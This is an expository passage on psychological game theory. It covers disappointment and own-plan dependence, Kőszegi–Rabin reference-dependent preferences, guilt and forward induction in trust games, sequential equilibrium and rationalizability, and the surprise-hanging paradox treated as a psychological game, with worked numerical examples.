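*Language-based Games* treats psychological and ordinary games as special cases of a more general class, rather than fitting psychological games into ordinary ones. An analyst first chooses a language, which is a set of statements that players might care about. A situation is a complete and consistent description in that language, and each player's utility is a function of the situation. Players can prefer one state of affairs to another only if the language can express the difference.

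If the language contains only statements about who does what, each situation corresponds to one combination of strategies, and we are back to an ordinary game. If we add statements of the form "Alice believes that…", including beliefs about beliefs, we get psychological games. Bob's wish to surprise Alice with a proposal then fits in a small table of his utilities:

| | Bob proposes | Bob does not propose |
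|---|---|---|
| **Alice expects a proposal** | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice does not expect one** | 1 | 0 |

This table has the same form as half of an ordinary payoff table, but Alice cannot choose between its rows because they are not actions. Nobody has to pay her for an accurate report.

The language can also be too coarse to express some differences. Suppose a shopper's language divides prices near $300 into bands of $10 and prices near $20,000 into bands of $500. The shopper can then care about the difference between $299 and $300, but not between $300 and $301, or between $20,000 and $20,050. Similarly, if a language can express only what Alice is certain of, it describes a 60 percent expectation and a 90 percent expectation the same way, so Bob's utility must be the same for both. An analyst can distinguish them by adding statements about probabilities to the language.

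With this generality, Nash equilibria need not exist. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass prove that rationalizable strategies do exist under mild conditions, but Bob's infinitely deep wish for surprise does not meet those conditions. The generality also makes it harder to say what a player would get from a different action. In an ordinary game, we replace one action with another and look up the new utility. In the language Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass use for beliefs, players are always sure of their own actions, so a description of Alice cooperating includes her belief that she is cooperating. If we change only the action, Alice defects while certain that she is cooperating. This is inconsistent, so it has no utility to look up.

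## What if the belief that matters is about one's own choice?

Disappointment depends on what a person expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a poker player who will win a million dollars unless her opponent draws one particular card. If the opponent draws it, she is certainly disappointed, but most people who didn't win a million dollars that day are not.

A person's expectations often depend on what she intends to do. If she plans to take a gamble with a large average gain, a small safe gain may disappoint her, though it would have satisfied her if she had planned on it. Economists use the term own-plan dependence when a person's plan, meaning her belief about what she will do, changes the value of her options. The 1989 framework excludes this because it lets a player's utility depend on her beliefs about other people's strategies but not on her own plan.

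### Two plans that both make sense

In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example, a player chooses between staying, which pays x, and betting, which pays 2 or 0 with equal chances. Her utility is

π − θ · max(E − (π + k), 0)

Here π is the money she receives and E is the average amount she expected before choosing. The number θ measures how much disappointment hurts her, and k is the largest shortfall that does not bother her.

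A plan doesn't bind her, so a rational plan is one that she would still want to carry out, given that she expects to. To test a plan, we work out E from it, hold E fixed and compare the two actions, just as we held the taxi driver's expectation fixed while comparing tips.

Let k = 0, θ = 2 and x = 0.6.

| Her plan | Expected money | Staying is worth | Betting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | **0.6** | ½ · 2 + ½ · (0 − 2 · 0.6) = 0.4 |
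| Bet | 1 | 0.6 − 2 · 0.4 = −0.2 | ½ · 2 + ½ · (0 − 2 · 1) = **0** |

Both plans are rational. If she planned to stay, losing the bet would disappoint her, so she prefers to stay. If she planned to bet, even the safe 0.6 would disappoint her, so she prefers to bet.

In ordinary one-person choice, two different plans can both be optimal only if the person is indifferent between them. This player is not indifferent, since she would lose 0.2 by abandoning either plan. She is also better off planning to stay and staying, which gives her 0.6, than planning to bet and betting, which gives her 0 on average.

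Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, show that the ordinary rule holds if a player's utility does not depend on her own plan. In that case, a mixed plan can be optimal only if each definite plan in the mixture is optimal too. Guilt and regret meet this condition. A tipper's guilt depends on what the driver expects, and regret depends on what another choice would have brought. Disappointment, anxiety and suspense can violate this condition.

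### When no definite plan works

Now let x and k both be ½, and let θ be 4.

Suppose she plans to stay, so she expects ½. Losing the bet would leave her ½ short, which is within her margin, so it would not disappoint her. Betting is then worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1 and staying is worth ½, so she would rather bet.

Suppose instead that she plans to bet, so she expects 1. Losing would leave her 1 short, which is ½ more than her margin, and would lower her payoff by 4 · ½ = 2. Betting is therefore worth ½ · 2 + ½ · (−2) = 0. Staying leaves her only ½ short, which doesn't disappoint her. It is worth ½, so she would rather stay.

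If she believes she will bet with probability q, she expects (1 − q) · ½ + q · 1 = ½ + q/2. Disappointment from losing the bet then lowers her payoff by 4 · q/2 = 2q, so betting is worth ½ · 2 − ½ · 2q = 1 − q. Staying is always worth ½.

| Probability she gives to betting | Expected money | Staying is worth | Betting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
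| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The only rational plan gives each action probability ½. The gift-giver who wanted to surprise someone also had no pure equilibrium, but that was because of the recipient's belief, whereas here the only belief involved is the player's own.

She must herself be unsure what she will do, so we also can't interpret her mixed plan as someone else's uncertainty about her. She could be unsure if she left the decision to a last-minute coin toss. The result would not change E, because she formed that expectation before the toss. It is less clear that a person who only thinks it over would end up exactly half convinced that she will bet.

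### Plans that people would like to keep but can't

Own-plan dependence can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time, even if she learns nothing new. With k = 0 and θ = 2 again, but a safe payment of only 0.45, planning to stay and then staying would give her 0.45. But if she expects only 0.45, betting is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · (−0.9) = 0.55, so she would bet when the time came. Because she can foresee this, she can't rationally expect to stay.

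Her only rational plan is to bet, which gives her 0 on average. She would be better off if someone removed the bet. An extra option never harms an ordinary decision-maker with consistent preferences in this way.

The conflict arises because choosing a plan in advance also sets her expectation, which is already fixed by the time she acts. If she expects 0.45, betting raises her average winnings without raising the expectation she judges them against. If she plans to bet from the start, she expects more, so losing hurts more.

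### Kőszegi and Rabin's theory

The best-known theory of this kind began with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Kahneman and Tversky largely left open what the reference point is, and many researchers took it to be the status quo.

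Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected. A worker who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, even if her previous salary was lower. Utility combines the ordinary value of the outcome with a gain–loss part that compares the outcome with the expectation.

If the person was uncertain, the model compares the outcome with each outcome she thought possible, weighted by its probability. Suppose that each dollar of gain adds 1 to gain–loss utility and each dollar of loss subtracts 3. (Including the dollar's ordinary value of 1, a dollar of gain counts for 2 and a dollar of loss for 4.) Someone who expected $0 or $100 with equal chances and receives $50 has a gain–loss utility of ½ · 50 − ½ · 3 · 50 = −50. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, she would feel no disappointment,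 because $50 is the average she expected.

A personal equilibrium is a plan that a person wants to carry out when her reference point is the expectation of carrying it out. This is the same idea as a rational plan. There can be several, so Kőszegi and Rabin define the preferred personal equilibrium as the one with the highest expected utility. They reason that a person can adopt any plan she knows she will follow. This argument is more convincing here than it would be in the tipping game, where Tipper could not choose the driver's expectation.

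*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) added the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, which applies when people commit to a decision long before its outcome. By the time the outcome arrives, a person's expectations have adjusted to her choice. She therefore judges each option against the expectations it would create, and picks the best.

In their example, a person faces a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. The table uses the weights above and also covers a premium of $80. For instance, if she expected to take the gamble, insuring for $55 is worth −55 + ½ · 45 − ½ · 3 · 55 = −115, because paying $55 is a gain compared with paying $100 and a loss compared with paying nothing.

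| Premium | What she expected | Insuring is worth | Gambling is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | To insure | **−55** | −90 |
| $55 | To gamble | −115 | **−100** |
| $80 | To insure | −80 | **−40** |
| $80 | To gamble | −190 | **−100** |

At $55, both plans are personal equilibria, and insuring is the preferred one because −55 is better than −100. At $80, she would abandon a plan to insure, so gambling is the only personal equilibrium. But if she had to commit months ahead, she would compare −80 with −100 and insure. With the same preferences, she would therefore refuse the insurance at a rental counter but buy it well in advance.

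Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory doesn't specify how quickly expectations adapt, so it may be unclear which equilibrium applies. The choice-acclimating version also makes some odd predictions. With these weights, a person would refuse a free 10 percent chance of $100. Its ordinary value is 10, but hoping for the prize adds 9 in expected gains and subtracts 27 in expected losses, for a total of −8. Kőszegi and Rabin mention experiments in which people valued a risky option below its worst possible outcome, but they suspect that people may not foresee how hope will affect them later.

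Personal equilibria exist under fairly general conditions if people may randomize among their options. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, extended this result to investors who trade over several periods in markets where they can't insure against every risk. They proved that a preferred personal equilibrium also exists, but they do not know whether there can be more than one. Their proof requires a smooth gain–loss function, which rules out the example above, where the slope changes suddenly between gains and losses.

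### Which expectation counts?

David Bell in 1985, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1986, had already modelled disappointment. In their theories, the person's expectation is based on the option she actually chooses, not the one she planned to choose, so the timing matches that of the choice-acclimating equilibrium. But they compare the outcome with a single number summarising the chosen gamble, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin compare it with every outcome the person thought possible.

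If we apply the earlier disappointment formula with Bell's timing, the multiple plans and the missing pure plan both disappear. With k = 0 and θ = 2, staying is worth x and betting is worth 0, so the player stays whether x is 0.6 or 0.45. With x = k = ½ and θ = 4, staying is worth ½ and betting is worth 0, so she stays here too. Both complications depend on her expectation staying fixed when she changes her mind.

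This assumption seems right for a decision at a shop counter, where she has no time to get used to a new expectation. It is harder to defend for a decision whose result arrives a year later.

### Do expectations really set the reference point?

Home insurance is one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples from outside the laboratory. The economist Justin Sydnor studied customers who could pay about $100 a year to lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Most of them did, even though they had a 5 percent chance of making a claim and so would save at most $25 a year on average.

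Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a premium is an expected cost and so does not feel like a loss, while an unexpected bill does. This explains why customers choose the lower deductible, but perhaps not why they pay so much for it. With the weights used above, the lower deductible is worth only $72.50 even in the choice-acclimating version. To justify paying $100, losses would have to count for a little over 4 in the gain–loss part, instead of 3. Customers may also give too much weight to small probabilities, which the model does not allow for.

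Experiments can test the theory more directly by changing what people expect. Kőszegi and Rabin predict an "attachment effect", in which people who thought they would probably get something will pay more for it. Suppose a pair of shoes has an ordinary value of $100 to a customer. She expects them to be free with probability q and otherwise far too expensive, but then finds them at a price in between. The table gives the highest price she would pay, depending on how much a dollar of loss subtracts from the gain–loss part if a dollar of gain adds 1.

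| Weight of a loss | Highest price if q = 0.2 | Highest price if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 | $90 |
| ½ | $127 | $107 |

Suppose higher expectations make a loss-averse customer willing to pay $30 more, and a customer who cares more about gains than losses willing to pay $20 less. If half the customers are of each kind, the average rises by only $5, and an experimenter who assumed that everyone was loss averse might conclude that expectations hardly matter.

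To address this problem, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses, then tested how expectations affected people's willingness to work and to exchange goods. Attitudes varied substantially and contradicted the assumption that everyone is loss averse. But the effect of changing expectations differed with people's attitudes, as theories of expectation-based reference points predict.

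Earlier work from the same project had similar results. *Heterogeneity of Loss Aversion and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2018) reported different effects for different types of people in an experiment with 607 subjects. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* found such differences in both an initial experiment and an exact replication.

These findings support Kőszegi and Rabin's idea that expectations serve as reference points, but weaken their assumption that losses matter more than gains to everyone. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that this assumption can lead economists to the wrong conclusion about the reference point. But allowing attitudes toward losses and gains to vary makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any average effect is then possible. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by measuring those attitudes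 beforehand.

Expectations may also affect people who do not plan rationally. A person may feel a loss when she gets less than she expected and still fail to predict her own choice. Evidence that expectations set reference points is therefore only indirect evidence for personal equilibrium, and even weaker evidence that people select the preferred personal equilibrium.

An expectation may also need to be on a person's mind to have an effect. In *Varying reference-point salience*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) studied professionals with incentives to perform well, in contests where the reference point was sometimes obvious and sometimes obscured. People just above the reference point, who had positive expectations, outperformed people just below it, who had negative ones, but only when the reference point was obvious. Kőszegi and Rabin's model has no variable for how noticeable a reference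 point is, so it cannot predict when the effect will disappear.

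## What changes when players move in turn and revise their beliefs?

In the 1989 framework, only the beliefs that players hold before the game begins can affect utility. That is enough for a gift or a taxi ride, where one person acts once. In a longer interaction, people revise their beliefs about others as they see them act, and the framework cannot represent motives that depend on these later beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it in four ways in 2009.

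First, utility can depend on updated beliefs. In one of their examples, Cleo suddenly pushes Dan over, and he wonders whether to splash a bucket of water over her. If she was trying to hug him, he would rather forgive her. His choice depends on what he now thinks she meant, so his beliefs from before the push aren't enough to determine it.

Second, utility can depend directly on other people's beliefs. For example, a doctor knows that prescribing the best treatment would reveal to an anxious patient how ill she is. He cares about her anxiety, which depends on what she will believe after he prescribes a treatment.

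Third, utility can depend on what other players planned. Suppose Ann invests money with Bob, who can share the proceeds or grab everything. If he shares, Ann can keep her part or destroy it. Grabbing may disappoint Ann if she planned to keep her part, but if she planned to destroy it, she expected nothing and Bob has no reason to feel guilty. Once Bob grabs the money, Ann can't carry out either plan, so a utility function that depended only on what people did could not distinguish the two cases.

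The fourth change is to the analysis rather than to utility. Reasoning alone may not be enough for Tipper to work out what the driver expects, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg also ask what players would do if they were rational and thought carefully about each other, without assuming that the players' beliefs are correct.

In the extended framework, player i's utility has the form

uᵢ(z, μ, s₋ᵢ)

where z is everything the players do, μ contains all players' beliefs at every point in the game, and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Each player has a belief for every point the game could reach, including points the player does not expect to reach. After an event that a player thought possible, the new belief follows from the old one by the ordinary rules of conditional probability. After an event to which the player gave no chance at all, those rules give no answer, and much of the disagreement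 about these games concerns what the player should believe then.

### Guilt in a trust game

In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a trust game to show how much updated beliefs can matter. Ann can stay out and get 5, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them 10, or grab, which gives him 14 and her nothing.

Ann cares only about her own money. Bob also feels the same kind of guilt as Tipper, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg call simple guilt. If E is the amount Ann expected before the game began, Bob's utility is

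(Bob's money) − θ · max(E − Ann's money, 0)

Ann can't expect more than 10, so Bob feels no guilt if he shares, and his payoff is 10. If he grabs, she gets nothing and his payoff is 14 − θE, so he shares if θE is greater than 4. The table shows his payoff from grabbing for several values of θ and E, in bold where sharing is better.

| θ | E = 5 | E = 8 | E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 11 |
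| 0.5 | 11.5 | 10 | **9** |
| 1 | **9** | **6** | **4** |

Bob doesn't know E, so he has to use his average guess about it, formed after he sees Ann trust him. If he shares, he never feels any guilt, even though the prospect of guilt made him share.

### What does Ann's trust reveal?

Ann gives up a guaranteed 5 when she trusts Bob. If she is rational, she must think he is at least 50 percent likely to share, so she expects at least 5. Bob can work this out, so his guilt from grabbing would be at least 5θ. If θ is above 0.8, that guilt outweighs the extra 4 he would get by grabbing, so he shares. Ann can work this out too, so she trusts him and expects the full 10. If Bob realises this, grabbing becomes even less attractive to him.

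Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player infers from earlier moves what another player was thinking. In ordinary games, such inferences are useful only for predicting what the other player will do next. Ann has no moves left to predict, but Bob still cares what she was thinking because it determines how guilty he would feel.

The argument rests on several assumptions, and each can fail.

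1. **Ann wants only money, is neutral towards risk and chooses what is best given her beliefs.** A generous Ann, or one who enjoys gambling, might trust Bob while expecting only 2. Her trust would then reveal less, and θ would have to be above 2 to make him share.
2. **Bob believes this about Ann even after she surprises him.** Suppose he was sure she would stay out. When she trusts him, he could conclude that she had a good reason, or that she is confused and her choice reveals nothing about what she expected.
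3. **Ann knows that θ is above 0.8.** Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this kind of assumption may be a stretch, except perhaps within a family or among friends. It matters for predicting Ann's choice but not Bob's, because he knows how guilty he would feel.
4. **Ann believes that Bob will reason in this way.** If she thinks he will simply take the larger sum, she stays out, and his willingness to share never comes to light.

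The second assumption seems the most delicate to me.

It requires Bob to keep believing in Ann's rationality even after she has done something he thought she would not do. But one kind of mistake would not change his choice. If Ann meant to stay out and trusted him by accident, she was expecting 5, so θ above 0.8 is still enough to make him share.

Extra options can strengthen the inference. In another example from the 2009 paper, Ann can split $2 evenly with Bob or invest it in one of several projects. If she invests, Bob either shares the proceeds evenly or grabs them. Suppose there are two projects, one that turns the $2 into $3 and one that turns it into $4, and let θ be 1.6.

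- If Ann chooses the small project, she has given up a certain $1, so she must expect at least $1. Grabbing is then worth at most 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 to Bob, and sharing is worth 1.5, so he shares.
- If the large project were the only one, choosing it would also show only that Ann expected at least $1. Grabbing could be worth as much as 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and sharing is worth 2, so he might grab.
- But Ann could have had $1.50 from the small project. By choosing the large one, she shows that she expects at least $1.50. Grabbing is then worth at most 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, so Bob shares.

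Ann therefore chooses the large project, which is safe only because she could have chosen the small one. With enough projects of intermediate size, any θ above 1 is sufficient. But each added project makes the argument longer, and Ann has to trust Bob to follow every step.

In the original trust game, forward induction doesn't determine whether Bob will share if θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. If θ is 0.5, for example, he shares only if he thinks Ann expected more than 8, and her trust shows only that she expected at least 5. A promise could help, because if Ann believes Bob's promise to share, she expects 10, and he would rather keep his word than disappoint her. But guilt alone gives her no reason to believe the promise, and if she doesn't, he feels less guilt about breaking it.

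### Why can't we start from the last move?

Backward induction is the usual way to solve an ordinary game in which players take turns. We find the last player's best choice, treat it as settled, and work out what the player before should do. If Bob cared only about money, he would grab, so Ann would stay out.

When θ is 0.5, this method fails at the first step. Bob's best choice depends on what Ann expected, which depends on what she thought he would do, and his choice is what we were trying to find. If θ is below 0.4, the method still works, because Bob grabs even if Ann expected 10.

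We can get around the problem by fixing the beliefs that belong to a proposed equilibrium, as before, and then applying backward induction. For θ = 0.5, three proposals pass this test:

| Proposed behaviour | E | Grabbing is worth | Sharing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann trusts, Bob shares | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Ann trusts, Bob shares with probability 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Ann stays out, Bob would grab | 5 | 11.5 | 10 |

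An ordinary game of this kind can have several such solutions only if some player is indifferent between outcomes. In the first and third rows, neither Ann nor Bob is indifferent.

### Learning something after the last move

Backward induction also ignores anything players learn after the last choice. This is harmless in an ordinary game, where nobody can act on that information and it can't change the payoffs, and game theorists usually don't specify it. In a psychological game, the information can change payoffs by changing beliefs, so expecting it can change what everyone does earlier in the game.

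Battigalli and Dufwenberg show this with a special case of a model of conformity by the economist Douglas Bernheim. People differ in how bright they like their clothes to be. Each person's taste t is a number between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely, and each person chooses a brightness c from the same range. Others see the clothes but not the taste, and form an average guess g about the taste of someone who wears c. The wearer's utility is

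−(t − c)² − (1 − g)²

The first term is the discomfort of wearing something other than one's favourite. The second is the loss of status from seeming to have a taste other than 1, the fashionable taste.

In one equilibrium, everyone wears 1. Observers then learn nothing from the clothes, so their average guess is 1 and nobody loses status. Suppose they would assume that anyone who wore something else had an extreme taste of 0 or 2. Someone with a taste of 1.6 gets −0.36 by conforming and −1 by wearing 1.6, so they conform. Nobody can do better by standing out, because the discomfort of conforming is never more than 1, which is the status they would lose.

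Now suppose everybody's taste becomes public after they have chosen their clothes. The person then loses 0.36 in status whatever they wear. Conforming is worth −0.72 and wearing their favourite, 1.6, is worth −0.36, so they wear their favourite, and so does everyone else. The options, the tastes and what people know when they choose are the same as before, and only what observers learn afterwards is different.

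The conformist equilibrium depends on observers judging people who stand out harshly. If observers instead guessed that someone wearing 1.3 had a taste of 1.3, the person with a taste of 1.6 would get −0.18 from wearing 1.3, which is better than conforming. Equilibrium behaviour can't show which judgement is right, because nobody stands out.

### Sequential equilibrium

To deal with beliefs about events that never happen, Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapted sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced for ordinary games in 1982. A sequential equilibrium specifies what each player would do and believe at every point in the game, including points never reached. Each action must be a best reply to the player's beliefs at that point. Beliefs of every order must match the strategies, as in a psychological Nash equilibrium. If a player makes an unexpected move, the others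 treat it as a mistake and do not revise their beliefs about what that player believes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that every finite game whose utilities are continuous in beliefs has at least one such equilibrium.

The treatment of unexpected moves matters in the trust game. Suppose θ is 1 and Ann plans to stay out because she is certain that Bob would grab. What should Bob think if she trusts him after all?

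In the 2009 version, a player's plan always matches what the player does, so Bob concludes that Ann trusted him on purpose. But he is still certain that she expected him to grab and leave her with nothing, so he can grab without guilt. Staying out is therefore an equilibrium however large θ is.

Battigalli and colleagues (2019) treat plans and actions separately. If Ann trusts Bob, he can then conclude that she planned to stay out and trusted him by mistake. She was expecting 5, so grabbing is worth only 9 to him and he shares. Ann would foresee this, so staying out is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, Ann trusts and Bob shares.

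Neither version lets Bob draw the most natural conclusion, which is that Ann trusted him because she thought he would share. In the trust game, forward induction at least agrees with one of the sequential equilibria. Battigalli and Dufwenberg constructed another game in which it agrees with none. Ann chooses Up, Middle or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Her payoffs are as follows:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
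|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: Down** | 0 | 3 |

Right is worth 1 to Bob. The value of Left depends on how much he would learn from Ann's choice about the probability she gave to Left. It is four times the difference between what his estimate of that probability would be after seeing Up and what it would be after seeing Down.

In a sequential equilibrium, Ann's choice never changes Bob's view of what she believed, so the difference is zero. He then chooses Right and she chooses Down. But a rational Ann chooses Up only if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to choose Left, and Down only if she thinks he is at most 1/3 likely to. If Bob takes this into account, the difference is at least 1/3 and Left is worth at least 4/3 to him. He therefore chooses Left, and Ann foresees this and chooses Up.

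The problem is real even though Bob's utility in this game is artificial. If players never revise their beliefs about each other's intentions, Bob could respond unkindly to an unexpectedly generous act because he still thinks Ann means to be unkind. The 2019 paper offers a remedy called Bayesian sequential equilibrium, in which a player can have several types with different beliefs and plans. Bob can then conclude from an unexpected act that Ann is a different type from the one he expected.

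### Reasoning without equilibrium

Rationalizability does not assume equilibrium. For games played in turns, the usual version relies on strong belief, meaning that a player keeps believing something until an event contradicts it. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he believes it after every move that a rational Ann could have made, even a surprising one.

Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2020), in *Epistemic game theory without types structures*, turned this idea into a procedure that eliminates combinations of behaviour and beliefs in rounds. In the trust game with θ = 1, it works like this:

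1. Eliminate every case in which Ann trusts Bob while expecting less than 5, or does something she did not plan to do.
2. Eliminate every case in which Bob grabs, or plans to, since he now believes that an Ann who trusts him expects at least 5.
3. Eliminate every case in which Ann stays out, since she now expects Bob to share.

Only trusting and sharing remain. The 2009 paper defined rationalizability for these games and proved that some behaviour always survives if utilities are continuous. But it allowed utility to depend on beliefs of every order, so there was no practical way to carry out the elimination. The 2020 paper limits utility to beliefs up to some fixed order, so the procedure has to check only one further order. For instance, Bob's guilt depends on Ann's first-order beliefs, so the procedure needs only his second-order beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues proved that it keeps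 exactly the behaviour and low-order beliefs that are possible when players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, and so on.

Reasoning alone does not always single out one outcome. If the players commonly know only that θ is between 0.2 and 1, all three outcomes survive the procedure, including the one in which Ann trusts Bob and he grabs. To get a prediction, we have to add an assumption about what Ann thinks θ is. In an example with the same structure, the 2019 paper assumes that Bob is either very prone to guilt or hardly prone to it, and that Ann thinks the first more likely. She then trusts him, and he shares if he is very prone to guilt and grabs if he is not. So Ann can be rational and still be badly wrong about Bob, which could not happen in an equilibrium where she knew his θ.

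If Ann and Bob played the same game repeatedly, thinking only about the current round, she would discover her mistake and stop trusting him. But if Bob would share and Ann is convinced that he would grab, she stays out every time and never learns that she is wrong. The 2019 paper calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, and the couple with the yearly chocolates were in one too.

Other work that doesn't assume equilibrium leaves out turn-taking. In *Common belief in rationality in psychological games*, Jagau and Perea study simultaneous-move games where only initial beliefs affect utility, so Bob's inference from Ann's trust has no counterpart there. Perea (2025), in *Common Belief in Rationality in Psychological Games*, explains how to treat a psychological game as a collection of one-person decision problems, and defines common belief in rationality with the same formal model that game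 theorists use for ordinary games.

Players can learn about each other's beliefs from signs of emotion as well as from moves. Battigalli and Generoso (2025), in *Games with Noisy Signals About Emotions*, extend strong rationalizability to players who notice imperfect signs of each other's emotions. When an emotion depends on a belief, such a sign is evidence about the belief. If θ is 0.5 and Ann looks nervous as she trusts Bob, he might infer that she expects little more than 5, and grab, but if she looks confident, he might infer that she expects nearly 10, and share.

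## How do the surprise hanging and Newcomb's problem look as psychological games?

The surprise hanging and Newcomb's problem are well-known puzzles about prediction. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, argued that both illustrate what game theorists already knew, that an extra option can make a player worse off. This can happen even if the option is better than the alternative whatever anyone expects, because having it changes what others expect.

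### The surprise hanging

A judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on one day next week, from Monday to Friday, and that the day will come as a surprise. The prisoner reasons that it can't be Friday, because if he were still alive on Thursday night, he would know that Friday was the day. That makes Thursday the last possible day, so he rules it out for the same reason. He rules out every other day in the same way and concludes that he is safe. As van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2015) tell the story, the hanging takes place on Wednesday and comes as a surprise.

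In another version, a teacher announces a surprise exam. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no consensus on the answer. Some logicians point out that the students' argument works only if "surprise" means that they can't deduce the date from this very announcement, and an announcement with that meaning contradicts itself. Other philosophers say that the announcement may be true but the students can't know that it is. In the simplest case, the week has only one day, and the teacher says that there will be an exam tomorrow and that the students don't know it. If they knew the first part, the second part would be false.

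Geanakoplos asks on which day the executioner should act to surprise the prisoner as much as possible, instead of analyzing the logic of the announcement.

### Choosing the day

The executioner is the only active player, and his utility depends on the prisoner's belief. Suppose the execution must take place on Monday or Tuesday. The executioner's utility is the prisoner's surprise, which is 1 minus the probability the prisoner assigned that morning to dying that day. If the prisoner assigns probability p to Monday, a Monday execution is worth 1 − p to the executioner. A Tuesday execution is worth 0, because a prisoner who survives Monday is certain he will die on Tuesday.

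Monday is better whenever p is below 1, so the executioner will choose Monday. A prisoner with correct beliefs knows this, so p is 1. The only equilibrium is an execution on Monday that the prisoner fully expects.

The executioner could do better if he could bind himself. Suppose a machine carries out the execution on Monday with probability p and otherwise on Tuesday, and the prisoner knows p. The average surprise is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Without the machine, the executioner might promise to let a fair coin decide. But if the prisoner believed him, Monday would give a surprise of 1/2 and Tuesday none, so the executioner would act on Monday even if the coin chose Tuesday. The prisoner can foresee this and won't believe the promise. In the gift game, an even mixture made both gifts equally good, but here the two days are equally good only when neither gives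 any surprise.

With three days, the best schedule for a machine is as follows.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of execution on this day | 3/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Prisoner's probability that morning, if still alive | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Surprise if it happens | 5/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average surprise is 25/64, or about 0.39. But if the executioner were free to choose and the prisoner believed in this schedule, the executioner would always act on Monday. The only equilibrium is again an expected execution on Monday. Geanakoplos also concludes that the executioner "cannot surprise him at all" because he can't commit to a random schedule.

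Like the prisoner's, this reasoning works backwards from the last day. The prisoner rules out every day and decides that he is safe, but in the game, ruling out the later days leaves Monday.

The equilibrium also requires that a prisoner who unexpectedly survived Monday would be certain of being hanged on Tuesday, because otherwise the executioner could surprise him somewhat by waiting.

Other measures of surprise give different schedules for the machine. *Maximizing Surprise* (Borwein, 2005) measures surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability the prisoner assigns that morning to being hanged that day. Chow reports the best five-day schedule under this measure, which Karl Narveson worked out for a teacher's quiz. The probabilities are about 16.2, 16.5, 17.1, 18.4 and 31.7 percent. The last day is the most likely because the chance of a Friday quiz makes the earlier days less predictable,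 even though a Friday quiz itself surprises nobody. With natural logarithms, the average surprise is 0.98, only slightly more than the 0.96 from making every day equally likely. Without commitment, the equilibrium is the same as before, with no surprise.

### Why is the prisoner in the story surprised?

The prisoner in the story thinks he is safe, so each morning he gives the execution no chance. A hanging on any day would then have a surprise of 1, so Wednesday is a best reply for the executioner, as any other day would be. This isn't an equilibrium, because the prisoner's belief is false. Geanakoplos's analysis predicts what would happen if the prisoner understood the executioner's situation and didn't talk himself into feeling safe, so it doesn't explain how the story ends.

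The calculation also assumed that the execution was certain to take place. Suppose instead that the executioner can release the prisoner at the end of the week, and that this is worth 0.3 to him. On the last day, he is willing to randomize between the two only if an execution is also worth 0.3, so the prisoner must think it 70 percent likely. The same is true on each earlier day. An execution now has a surprise of 0.3 on any day, including the last, but the executioner does no better than if he had planned to release the prisoner from the start. The logician Raymond Smullyan made a related point about the exam, which is that a student can be surprised on the last day only if he doubts the teacher's word that there will be one.

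Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, argue that ordinary game theory is enough to deal with the puzzle. They make the students active players who decide each day whether to anticipate the exam. In one two-day version, if the students wrongly anticipate an exam on the first day, the week ends without one. If they don't anticipate one on the first day and none is given, there must be an exam on the second day, and the students anticipate it.

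Suppose, for example, that the teacher gets 1 from an exam the students didn't anticipate, −1 from one they did, and 0 if they anticipate an exam that doesn't come, and that the students get the opposite. In equilibrium, the teacher gives the exam on the first day with probability 1/3 and the students anticipate it with probability 2/3. The exam surprises them with probability 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9.

So the ordinary game has some surprise in equilibrium, but only because a false alarm lowers the students' payoff. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla also consider a version where the exam must take place and the week continues after a false alarm. Under their payoffs, the students lose nothing by anticipating the exam on both days, so they do, and it never surprises them. This contradicts their claim that surprise is possible in that version.

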